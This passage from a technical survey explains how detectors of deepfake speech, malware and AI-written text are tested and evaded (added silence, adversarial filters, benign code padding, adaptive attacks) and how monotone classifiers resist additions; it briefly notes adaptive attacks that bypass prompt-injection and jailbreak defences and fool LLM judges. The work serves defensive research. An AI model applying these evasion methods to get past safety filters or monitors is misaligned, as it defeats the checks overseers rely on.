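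Cutting the frequencies below 2 kHz from both genuine and fake speech hurt all five detectors, which Rubio and colleagues interpret as damage to real evidence. The third detector's results support this interpretation. Its detection cost rose ninefold when both classes lost these frequencies but fell by about a third when only the fakes did, so the harm came from genuine speech that it had started to reject. GSM telephone compression, a channel effect, raised the detection costs of the second and third detectors by similar proportions (0.81 and 0.68).

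### Holding out attacks, sources and periods

Researchers can only edit cues they already suspect. To look for other shortcuts, they can test a classifier on entire attack types, sources or time periods that are missing from its training data. Liu tested prompt-injection detectors on tool outputs this way.

In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) call a test "cross-domain" if its attacks, recording conditions or speakers differ from those in training. They cite AASIST, a detector with an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83% on ASVspoof 2019 and 34.8% on In-The-Wild, a collection of deepfakes found on the internet. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), a detector trained on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 9.07% on that dataset and 43.13% on a new collection of fakes made with neural audio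 codecs, which are neural networks that compress audio. The same design trained on the new collection had an EER of 20.35% there and 51.63% on ASVspoof 5, no better than guessing.

Detectors that perform equally well on test data from the dataset they were trained on can perform very differently on another dataset. In *SpAArSIST*, Firc, Staněk and colleagues (2026) compared 22 versions of one detector, all trained on ASVspoof 5. Two of them had equal error rates of 4.98% and 5.05% on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set, but 25.40% and 2.82% on the In-The-Wild dataset.

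A test set is no longer held out once researchers use it to choose a design. Firc and colleagues ranked their versions partly by the results on In-The-Wild, so the top version's 2.82% is probably a little optimistic as an estimate for another source. Beheshti and colleagues report an EER of 4.94% on In-The-Wild for a detector that uses four layers of XLS-R, but they had ranked the layers on six test sets, including In-The-Wild.

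A detector can also be trained on old data and tested on later data, as Lowd and Meek did with spam. This tests it against any changes attackers made in between. But the attackers may not have known about the detector, and may change their methods more once they do.

Researchers can't tell from a failure on held-out data what caused it. AASIST might have relied on silence, on traces of particular speech programs or on clean recordings, and they would have to edit each cue to find out.

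### A benchmark with deliberate attacks

Most collections of fake speech contain the ordinary output of speech programs. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition of the ASVspoof competition to include adversarial attacks. The organisers trained stand-in detectors and speaker verifiers, and contributors tuned their speech programs to fool them. Seven of the 16 attacks in the evaluation set also use adversarial filters, which alter the sound of a finished fake. The Malafide filter targets spoofing detectors, and the Malacopula filter targets speaker verifiers.

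The evaluation set has 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes. None of its attacks appears in the training or development data, but half build on an algorithm in the development data. Two established detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, had equal error rates of 36.04% and 29.12%. The best competitor limited to the official data reached 8.61%, and the best with outside data reached 2.59%.

Four attacks appear both with and without a filter, which isolates the filter's effect. The table gives the equal error rates (EERs) of a recent detector from *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026).

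| Source of the fake | Added filter | EER without filter | EER with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZMM-TTS (text-to-speech) | Malafide | 0.76% | 3.48% |
| Variant of ToucanTTS (text-to-speech) | Malacopula | 1.49% | 4.97% |
| DiffVC (voice conversion) | Malacopula | 1.61% | 4.16% |
| Voice conversion with real background noise | Malacopula | 0.88% | 4.16% |

The filters multiplied the error rate by 2.6 to 4.7. These attacks are still mild in one respect: the organisers finalised the recordings in 2024, so nobody designed them to fool this detector.

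Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* that ARCAS 290M, a newer commercial detector, has an EER of 0.14% on the same evaluation set. They work for the company that sells it, and they acknowledge that such a benchmark doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

### Counting errors for each type of fake

Suppose a test contains 900 fakes from nine crude programs and 100 from one good program. If a detector accepts none of the first group and half of the second, its average false acceptance rate is 5%. Criminals who learn this will use the good program, and half of their attempts will succeed. Adding more crude fakes to the test would lower the average without improving security.

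ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing biometric systems against fakes, counts false acceptances separately for each type of fake. It calls each attempt to use the system a "presentation". The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attempts with one type of fake that the system accepts as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as fake. The highest APCER across all types is the most informative summary, because an attacker can choose which type to use.

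Selvarajan and colleagues borrow these terms but calculate APCER over all fakes together. On ASVspoof 5, ARCAS missed 302 of 542,086 fakes, an APCER of 0.06%. But 146 of those misses were among the 34,414 fakes made by one program, YourTTS. For YourTTS fakes alone, the APCER was 0.42%, nearly eight times the overall rate.

YourTTS was also the hardest attack for Farhadipour and colleagues' detector, with an EER of 7.74%, compared with 3.60% overall and 0.48% for the easiest attack. Separate EERs still understate the problem, because each uses its own threshold and a working system has only one. At the overall EER threshold, the detector rejects only 3.60% of genuine speech, compared with 7.74% at the YourTTS threshold. It is therefore more lenient and must accept at least 7.74% of the YourTTS fakes.

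The type of attack that is hardest to detect differs between detectors. For the system in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026), the attacks hardest to tell from genuine speech included six of the seven filtered attacks and MaryTTS, an older text-to-speech program.

### Does the altered input still work?

A detector usually turns an input into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, before judging it. Researchers can attack the detector by changing those numbers directly, but this test can overstate the danger. For a malware filter like Cylance's, a search might find a list of 7,000 numbers that the filter scores as harmless, but perhaps no program has those numbers, or the only programs that do are no longer harmful.

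A test can also understate the danger if it allows only tiny changes to the input, as many studies of image classifiers do. An attacker can easily add a second of silence or 60 kilobytes of game strings, though either would exceed almost any such limit.

A realistic test has to produce a file, voice or message and check that it still serves the attacker's purpose. Skylight Cyber checked that its altered password stealer still ran. A cloned voice has to get past the spoofing detector and also match the customer's voiceprint. In *Malafide* (2023), filters designed with full knowledge of a detector raised the equal error rate of the combined system, detector plus speaker verifier, to 11.2% when the detector was AASIST, 7.0% when it was RawNet2 and 1.6% when it was built on a large speech model. Longer filters distorted the speech so much that it no longer fooled the speaker verifier.

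*Malacopula* (2024) reports a similar trade-off. Its filter made fakes better at fooling three speaker verifiers but lowered the most common speech quality scores from about 3 or 4 out of 5 to between 1 and 2. Speech of that quality might get past an automatic system, but probably not a person on the line. The paper also describes the filtered speech as easy to detect, but Farhadipour and colleagues' detector made more errors on it than on the unfiltered versions.

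### Adaptive attacks

Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it with adaptive attacks, but these tests are often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all had come with adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 defences and found that most added no robustness.

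They read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might fail, built an attack and revised it when it didn't work. Most of their attacks use a loss function *L* that is high when the classifier is wrong. Starting from a normal input, the attack repeatedly computes

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · g)

where *g* is the direction in which *L* rises fastest, α is the size of the step, and Proj brings the result back within the permitted amount of change.

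This search can fail even when the classifier is easy to fool. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the *k* largest numbers in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which numbers survive, so the output changes abruptly and its slope doesn't show the attacker which way to change the input. Inputs that fool the network still exist, and an attacker may find them by comparing scores instead of following the slope. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average over many runs, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer could repeat a test message.

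Many of the original tests reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a loss that didn't reliably correspond to fooling the classifier. No single attack would have beaten all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated.

Those defences were for older classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to break its rules).

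A successful adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one shows only that these attackers failed with the time, knowledge and number of tries they had. A report therefore needs to state all three.

### How many tries are enough?

Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

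p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

If 100 imitation attempts all fail to fool the classifier, the test rules out success rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but it does not rule out a rate of 2%. As a rule of thumb, *n* attempts without a success give an upper bound of about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

The upper bound for each type of fake is higher when the attempts are split among several types. With ten types and ten attempts at each, it is about 26%.

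A low rate per try also offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each independent try succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are seldom independent. Sending the same file to the same detector 100 times normally gives the same answer each time, so resending it doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. Similarly, the 3% bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

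### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| This cue doesn't predict the label in the dataset | Train a small classifier on the cue alone |
| The detector doesn't depend on this cue | Remove the cue and swap it between classes, with a comparison edit to measure damage |
| Copying this cue doesn't get fakes accepted | Add it to working fakes and keep the threshold fixed |
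| The detector works on new kinds of fake | Hold out whole attack types, sources and later periods, and don't use them to choose the design |
| No known type of fake gets through often | Report the error rate for each type at one threshold, with enough examples of each |
| The defence withstands an informed attacker | Attack it adaptively, with a stated budget of knowledge, time and tries |
| Fewer than 1% of attempts succeed | Make about 300 independent attempts without a success |

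## Can training or model design remove the weakness?

A second classifier also relies on cues that are easy to copy, so many researchers have tried to fix the first one instead. They change its training data, training objective or design. Some of these changes come with a mathematical proof of robustness, but each proof covers only certain kinds of imitation.

### Changing the training data

Developers can balance a cue by choosing training examples so that it is equally common in both classes. They can randomise it, for instance by saving every picture, real or generated, at a random JPEG quality. Or they can copy the cue onto untrusted examples, as an attacker would, and add these imitations to the training data, labelled "untrusted".

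In the earlier calculation with two cues, the intended cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 98%. Balancing the shortcut makes its "genuine" reading equally likely in both classes. That reading then multiplies the odds by 1 and gets a weight of ln 1 = 0, so the classifier uses only the intended cue.

Suppose the developers instead copy the shortcut onto half of the fakes. Genuine inputs still have it 98% of the time, and fakes now have it 51% of the time. Finding the shortcut multiplies the odds that an input is genuine by 0.98/0.51, or about 1.9, while not finding it divides them by 0.49/0.02, or 24.5. The shortcut is now weak evidence that an input is genuine, though its absence is still strong evidence of a fake. With a 50% threshold, the classifier accepts an input only if both cues look genuine.

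| Training data | Genuine inputs refused | Ordinary fakes accepted | Fakes with the copied shortcut accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Shortcut balanced | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Shortcut copied onto half of the fakes | 11.8% | 0.2% | 10% |

Both fixes stop most imitations, but they make the classifier reject at least five times as many genuine inputs. This is because the shortcut predicted well on ordinary data, and the classifier can now use it less, or not at all. Randomising can also damage real evidence, since heavy compression removes the traces that an image generator leaves.

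All these methods require someone to identify the cue first. For example, developers would balance the length of the opening silence in voice recordings only if they suspected that it mattered. If the data contain another shortcut, training then favors that one instead. When Mohammed and Zhang made packing more common in legitimate programs, their classifiers began to rely on certificate bytes. Training on imitations of one cue can also protect against similar cues. The LLM judge that Zhao and colleagues retrained on cut-off replies also rejected empty replies that were not in its training data, but later searches found others that it accepted.

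### Training against attacks

Adversarial training automates the search for imitations. An attack algorithm looks for altered inputs that fool the current model, and training corrects the model on them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, write the objective as

minimise over θ: Σ max over x′ in D(x) of L(y, f_θ(x′))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *L* is the loss, *y* is the correct label, and *D(x)* is the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker may make. The maximisation finds the most damaging version of each training example, and the minimisation adjusts the model to classify that version correctly.

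Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to name a cue, but someone has to choose *D(x)*, the set of changes the model is trained to withstand. If it contains only tiny changes to a recording, training doesn't protect against an added second of silence. If it contains too much, the false alarm rate rises sharply, because an attacker who may add anything can make malware look almost the same as a legitimate file, and a model that learns to block such malware also blocks the legitimate file. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier attempts at adversarial training that raised false alarm rates to as much as 85% for PDF files and to 67% for Android apps.

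Chen and colleagues chose a narrower set of changes for their own PDF filters. The objects in a PDF form a tree, and one of their attackers could insert anything under a single branch of the root, while another could delete anything under a single branch. After adversarial training on both kinds of change, a filter caught 84.6% of malicious files when a standard attack inserted material. But they couldn't prove, for any file, that the filter would catch it whatever was inserted under a single branch. The method of proof is cautious, so the filter may in fact catch some files whatever is inserted, but the 84.6% applies only to the attack they tried.

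Building the proof into training gave better results. For each example, the researchers calculated an upper limit on the loss over every permitted change, and trained the filter to lower that limit. One filter trained this way provably caught 99.77% of malicious files after any insertion under one branch. Its false alarm rate was 0.59%, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary network.

Ordinary adversarial training also works better than it did in early attempts. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) trained Windows malware detectors on 1,033 altered programs. They tested each detector with eight attacks on 200 malicious programs it had caught. Before this training, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, still blocked 81% of the programs under all eight attacks. Afterwards, about 95% of attacks failed, and the random forest's AUC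 rose slightly, from 0.962 to 0.976. The attacks all came from one software package and had 60 seconds each, so a more patient or inventive attacker might do better.

### Looking for cues that hold across sources

Another approach trains on data from several sources and penalises cues whose reliability varies between them. The metal token in the earlier X-rays might predict pneumonia at one hospital and mean nothing at another, while the signs of disease in the lungs should be much the same at both. One common version, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), minimises

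Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ · (dLₑ(w · f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where *Lₑ* is the loss on source *e* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures whether that source alone would favour making the model's scores more extreme or less. If a cue is very reliable at one source and weak at another, no single weight suits both, and the penalty is high.

Invariant training assumes that a shortcut's reliability varies among the training sources. A cue that attackers haven't copied yet may be equally reliable in all of them, so the method would keep it. For example, strings from a popular game could mark harmless programs at every source and in every month until someone appends them to malware.

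Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested several detectors, including TIF, which looks for features that stay reliable over time. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, uploaded between 2021 and 2024, about a tenth of which were malware. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured its performance over 30 months from July 2022.

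Without attacks, TIF had an F1 score of 39.6%, slightly better than the 37.5% of DeepDrebin, an older neural network. But TIF's stability over time gave no protection against imitation. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could disguise all the malware that either detector caught. An attacker who knew nothing about the features or the model could disguise 57.4% of it from TIF and 49.5% from DeepDrebin by adding random code from harmless apps.

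### Monotone classifiers

A monotone classifier blocks the additive attack by design. Let *S* be the set of features in an input, *A* any set of features that an attacker adds, and *f* the suspicion score. The classifier is monotone if, for every *S* and *A*,

f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S)

Now suppose that it blocks every input with a score of at least *t*, and that it blocks a certain piece of malware. Then

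f(S) ≥ t, because the classifier blocks the malware

f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S) ≥ t, so it also blocks the malware with the additions

The proof holds no matter how much the attacker adds, how many times they try or what they know about the model. It also covers cues that the developers have never thought of, which balancing and adversarial training aren't guaranteed to handle.

A linear filter is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Adding good words to spam then can't lower its spam score, even if a spammer adds a thousand of them. A neural network is monotone if it has no negative weights between layers and its activation functions never decrease as their inputs increase. Some programs that build decision trees can also enforce monotonicity.

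The guarantee depends on which features the classifier uses. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues sorted the features of Windows programs by how easily an attacker could change them. An attacker can import an extra library function without using it, but removing one that the malware needs is harder. Such features are safe to use because attackers can easily change them in only one direction. The researchers dropped features that attackers can freely change, such as the internet addresses that the malware contacts, and kept all or part of 8 of their 13 feature categories.

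Incer and colleagues also merged the features for two kinds of import into one. A program can import a function either when it starts or while it runs, and an attacker can easily switch between the two. With separate features, the switch would remove one and add the other, which would break the guarantee.

Incer and colleagues trained and tested their monotone classifier on more than a million programs. It caught 62% of later malware at a false alarm rate of 1%. Its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an ordinary classifier with access to all the features, a gap they call the cost of security. The rate was lower both because the monotone classifier lost some features entirely and because it could use the rest in only one direction.

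A sign of good behaviour can now count in a program's favour only if an attacker can't add it, which rules out most signs. If malware authors can remove a trusted signature but can't obtain one, they can add the feature "has no trusted signature" but can't remove it, so a monotone classifier can safely treat that feature as suspicious. Legitimate programs with a trusted signature benefit because they lack the feature.

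But some attackers do obtain signatures. Microsoft, which added monotone models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018, reported in 2019 that several malware families carried certificates from trusted authorities. In many cases the attackers had posed as real companies to get them. Microsoft's monotone models therefore ignored certificates, along with all other signs of a clean file. They caught less malware overall than the ordinary models, but they caught some that the ordinary models missed because of its clean-looking features. One of the monotone models blocked malware on about 200,000 devices a month.

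Microsoft ran these models alongside the ordinary ones and used another model to combine their scores. The guarantee still holds if an alarm from a monotone model always blocks the file. If the final model weighs that alarm against benign scores from the ordinary models, an attacker might still get through by adding clean features.

Monotonicity also suits detectors that watch a program while it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies it to logs of a program's actions, where each new line can only raise the suspicion score. Malware can't lower the score by doing harmless things, so the detector can stop the program as soon as the score reaches the threshold.

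The extra false alarms can be a serious problem when attacks are rare. In Chen and colleagues' tests on PDF files, monotone decision trees flagged about 1.8% of harmless files, roughly 25 times the 0.07% flagged by an ordinary neural network. The two models differ in other ways too, so monotonicity may not explain the whole gap.

### Two routes to robustness by design

Gimenez and colleagues set out a more general theory. They write P ≤ P′ if an attacker can turn program P into program P′ with the changes available to them. A detector is robust if, whenever it blocks P and P ≤ P′, it also blocks P′. They describe two ways to build such a detector:

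- Use only features that the attacker can't change, with any classifier.
- Use only features that the attacker can increase but not decrease, with a monotone classifier.

They consider the first impractical for malware because attackers can change almost every feature of a program at least partly. It is more practical where the developer's own software supplies the feature, as with the gap in position numbers that helped language models separate system text from user text.

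Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on some set of features. This doesn't help anyone find such features without already having a robust detector, because the feature can simply be the detector's own verdict. If no permitted change turns "blocked" into "allowed", and "blocked" counts as the higher value, then a permitted change never lowers the verdict.

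They compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features chosen for being hard to reduce, such as the number of sections in a program and the number of functions it imports. They also tried keeping only the EMBER features that never decreased in the 1,033 example attacks. The robustness column shows the share of malicious programs that stayed blocked under all eight attacks.

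| Classifier | Features | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 0.762 | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| Random forest | EMBER features that never decreased | 0.952 | 100% |

On the full EMBER set, the monotone trees were no more robust than ordinary ones. EMBER records what proportion of a file's readable text each character makes up. If 30 of 100 characters are suspicious, an attacker can reduce their proportion from 30% to 15% by adding 100 others. A monotone classifier can then give the file a lower score, because adding text has reduced a feature.

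Most of the robustness came from choosing better features. The random forest with the reduced EMBER set kept nearly all of its accuracy and resisted every attack tested, although it isn't monotone. It isn't guaranteed to resist a new attack, because an increase in some feature can still lower its malware score. The monotone trees with the hand-picked features have that guarantee, provided that attackers can't reduce those features, but their AUC was far lower.

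Gimenez and colleagues also built a network called ERDALT that learns to combine features into new ones that attacks can't reduce. For example, an attacker might replace one Windows command for creating files with an equivalent one. The count of the first command falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. Incer and colleagues had merged the two kinds of import by hand for the same reason. ERDALT reached an AUC of 0.930 and a robustness of 96.0%. It learns from example attacks, so it can miss substitutions that don't appear in them.

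### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps, to reduce the loss of accuracy. It treats an app as a set of strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. Most detectors of this type record only whether each string on a fixed list is present. In their study, the older detectors all used the same list of 10,000 strings. Of the distinct strings in apps uploaded after the training year, 85% had not appeared during that year, so a fixed list can't include them.

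MalSets uses a general text encoder, rather than a fixed list, to turn each string into 3,072 numbers. A small network then reduces these to 200 numbers called channels. For each channel, MalSets takes the largest value among all the app's strings. The score is a weighted sum of these 200 maxima, with no negative weights.

A standard neural network effectively adds the values in each channel instead of taking the maximum. Suppose there are two channels, and a malicious app has two features with the values (3, 0) and (1, 2). If the attacker adds a benign feature with the values (−3, 4), the sums change from (4, 2) to (1, 6), and the maxima change from (3, 2) to (3, 4). The table shows the scores with and without a negative weight in the final layer.

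| How the model combines features | Final weights | Score before | Score after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 and −0.5 | 3 | −2 |
| Sum | 1 and 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Maximum | 1 and −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 and 0.5 | 4 | 5 |

Only the last model is monotone. Adding something to the input can't lower a maximum, and because the model has no negative weights, a higher maximum can't lower the score. A model that uses sums instead is monotone only if the features can't be negative. The features in MalSets can't be, so Herzog and colleagues could also test a monotone version that used sums. Its F1 was 36.3%, compared with 38.4% for the version that used maxima.

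Herzog and colleagues tested five attackers, each of whom could add up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. Two attackers added fragments at random, one of them without knowing which features the detector used. Two others used the detector's responses to guide their choices. The fifth knew the whole model and at each step added the fragment that lowered the score most. The researchers calculated the results from lists of the features that each fragment adds, without building all the altered apps.

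The table compares MalSets with some of the other detectors. The third column gives the share of detected malware that the fifth attacker could disguise. For the last column, this attacker altered all the malware from January 2022 onwards, and the monthly updates could include the disguised apps with correct labels.

| Detector | F1 without attacks | Malware disguised | F1 under lasting attack, with updates |
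|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 100% | 17.4% |
| TIF | 39.6% | 100% | 1.9% |
| DRMD (trained by reinforcement learning) | 43.6% | 100% | 32.3% |
| MalSets with an ordinary final layer | 48.1% | 96.5% | 36.7% |
| DeepDrebin made monotone | 13.1% | 0% | 13.1% |
| MonoGBT (monotone trees) | 23.9% | 0% | 23.9% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

None of the five attackers got any malware past the monotone detectors by disguising it. The proof already implied this, so the detectors' performance without attacks is more informative. MalSets did much better than the earlier monotone designs and slightly better than DeepDrebin. But it did worse than DRMD and TIF, and its F1 was about a fifth lower than it was with an ordinary final layer.

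All these F1 scores are low. The result tables don't give separate false alarm rates, but if 95 of 1,000 apps are malware and a detector raises 95 alarms, an F1 of 38.4% means about 36 alarms are correct and 59 are false. The detector also misses the other 59 malicious apps before anyone disguises them, and the guarantee doesn't help with those.

A monotone detector can't avoid some errors. If every feature it uses from a malicious app also appears in some harmless app, it has to give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't block the malicious app without blocking the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues report that this affects 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all of them. The share falls because more features make malicious apps easier to distinguish from harmless ones.

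The text encoder may matter less than these figures suggest. A simpler monotone version used a fixed list of 100,000 strings instead of a text encoder and took maxima in the same way. Its F1 was 40.5%, slightly higher than MalSets's, but MalSets did better on a measure of how well a detector's confidence identifies its mistakes.

Retraining on disguised apps can rival monotonicity. The strongest attack cut the F1 of the version with an ordinary final layer from 48.1% to 2.3% when the updates contained no disguised apps. Including them raised F1 to 36.7%, and the remaining gap to MalSets is small compared with the variation between training runs. Analysts label the apps the detector is least certain about, so in another test the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident that the app was harmless, making analysts less likely to choose it. The F1 of the ordinary version then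 fell to 30.3%, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%. Retraining works only if someone finds the disguised apps and labels them correctly. MalSets doesn't need this, but a team that seldom faces such attacks would lose about 10 points of F1 for protection it rarely uses.

### Removal, obfuscation and broken extraction

The proof assumes that the attacker only adds features. If the malware encrypts the name of a suspicious function, the detector can no longer read the string and the score can fall. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their tests, although they acknowledge that attackers can use both.

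Chen and colleagues' monotone PDF filters provably caught about 99% of malicious files after any insertion. When the attacker could delete anything under one branch of the PDF's tree structure, they could prove the same for at most 9% of files, and for none after deletions under two branches. A practical attack, which moved the malicious code to another part of the PDF and deleted other objects, got every file past a monotone filter by changing ten features or fewer. The altered files still worked.

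Chen and colleagues trained a filter against both insertion and deletion, and it was harder to evade. It provably caught 99% of malicious files after any deletion under one branch and 89% after unrestricted insertion, with a false alarm rate of 1.89%. They also designed an attack for this filter. After three weeks of that attack, the filter still caught 44% of the malicious files in the test.

Attackers can also try to disrupt the software that extracts the features. A monotone score does not protect against an addition that makes existing features disappear. For example, if a detector reads only the beginning of a file, added material can push the malicious part beyond what it reads. The voice detectors that Rubio and colleagues tested with four seconds of added silence may have had this weakness.

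### Speech, images and free text

A developer could apply the same idea to speech by dividing a recording into short pieces, scoring each one separately and taking the highest suspicion score. Silence added before or after a fake wouldn't lower the scores of the pieces that contain speech, as long as it didn't change where the pieces begin and end. Background noise could still lower them, because it mixes with the speech and changes every piece. The detector would also raise more false alarms on long recordings. If each piece of genuine speech has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a recording with 100 pieces is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

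An object added to an image usually covers part of the original, so it removes features as well as adding them. Compression and resizing change the whole image. The altered image therefore seldom keeps all the original features, and the proof doesn't apply.

Text is harder still, because added words can change the meaning of the existing text. A fraudulent email becomes a warning if someone puts "Here is an example of a scam" above it. A monotone filter must give the warning at least as high a suspicion score as the scam, so it would block security advice that quotes attacks. If a filter let the added sentence lower the score, a fraudster could include the same sentence where the victim wouldn't notice it.

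Scoring each passage separately is a partial solution. Herzog and colleagues note that other researchers used this approach against good-word attacks on spam filters, but that an attacker could add innocent words inside the suspicious passage. The attacker could also spread an instruction over several passages that look harmless on their own. A language model interprets each passage using the others, which helps it understand the text but also lets an added sentence change how it interprets the rest.

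Monotone classifiers suit filters that detect signs of harm, because an input can pass by showing none. A bank's voice check, however, needs positive evidence that the caller is the customer. If it ignored every reassuring cue that an attacker might copy, including the customer's voice, it could not recognise the customer.

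## Which signs of trust stay reliable when copying them pays?

A bank's voice check gives less protection the more closely copies of a customer's voice resemble genuine recordings. Other signs are more reliable, either because faking them would take more money or effort than it's worth, or because they require a secret that the impostor doesn't have.

### A limit on any classifier that sees only the input

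Let P(x) be the probability that a genuine input is x, and Q(x) the probability that an imitation is x. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs A:

d = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

A classifier accepts some set of inputs. If that set is A, the classifier accepts a share P(A) of genuine inputs and a share Q(A) of imitations, so the two acceptance rates can't differ by more than d. In terms of the two error rates,

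FAR ≥ 1 − FRR − d

If d = 0.2 and the bank accepts 95% of genuine callers, it must accept at least 75% of the imitations. To accept 95% of genuine callers and only 1% of imitations, it would need inputs with a d of at least 0.94. A better model or more training data can bring a classifier closer to this limit but can't get it past the limit.

Suppose that recordings come in four kinds, from very natural to slightly odd.

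| Kind of recording | Share of genuine recordings | Share of imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Very natural | 40% | 25% |
| Natural | 30% | 25% |
| Ordinary | 20% | 25% |
| Slightly odd | 10% | 25% |

The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, and half their sum is 20 points, so d = 0.2. A classifier that accepts the first two kinds accepts 70% of genuine recordings and 50% of imitations, which is the full 20-point gap. But a bank couldn't refuse 30% of its customers. If the classifier rejects only half of the slightly odd recordings, it accepts 95% of genuine recordings and 87.5% of imitations. The limit of 75% is therefore a best case.

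*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applied this standard result to detectors of AI-written text, where d shrinks as language models write more like people. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the argument assumes a single, known distribution for human writing. Schnell (2026) objects in *Who Wrote This?* that no such distribution exists, because a schoolchild in an exam writes very differently from a scientist using a second language. A detector has to work for each group, and d may be large for one and small for another.

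In a 2023 experiment cited by Schnell, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. The detectors apparently treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, so help from an AI made the essays look more human. Those detectors are now old, and a later study found that detectors built for one particular exam's essays separated human from AI writing almost perfectly, with no such bias against non-native speakers.

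### More evidence raises the limit

The limit applies to one observation, and a longer call or a second document is a different observation with its own d. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a detector is given n independent samples from the same source, their combined d approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/d², where d is the value for a single sample, so halving d roughly quadruples the number needed.

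Suppose a cue appears in 60% of genuine sentences and 40% of imitated ones, so d = 0.2 for a single sentence. A detector accepts a speaker if more than half of the speaker's sentences contain the cue.

| Sentences | Genuine speakers accepted | Imitations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind cases such as a social media account with many posts. The calculation assumes that the posts are independent and all come from one source, but an attacker can mix real posts with generated ones. A caller's sentences also come from the same voice and microphone, so each new sentence adds less evidence than the table suggests. If the imitator uses the cue exactly as often as genuine speakers do, d is zero for any number of sentences.

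A difference can also exist but be useless to a detector. Language models pick their words with pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a short starting value. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* acknowledges that this may put d close to 1 in theory, but argues that detectors may be unable to find the difference in a reasonable time. A useful sign of trust therefore needs a difference that is easy to check and hard to reproduce.

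### Signs that cost impostors more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, used education to show how a sign can stay informative when anyone can acquire it. Employers can't directly see how productive an applicant will be. A degree can still indicate this, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that less productive people find it harder to get.

Suppose acceptance is worth 100 to anyone who gets it, and a sign costs honest senders 20.

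| Sender | Cost of the sign | Net gain from buying it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sender | 20 | 80 |
| Impostor, if faking is expensive | 150 | −50 |
| Impostor, if faking is cheap | 40 | 60 |

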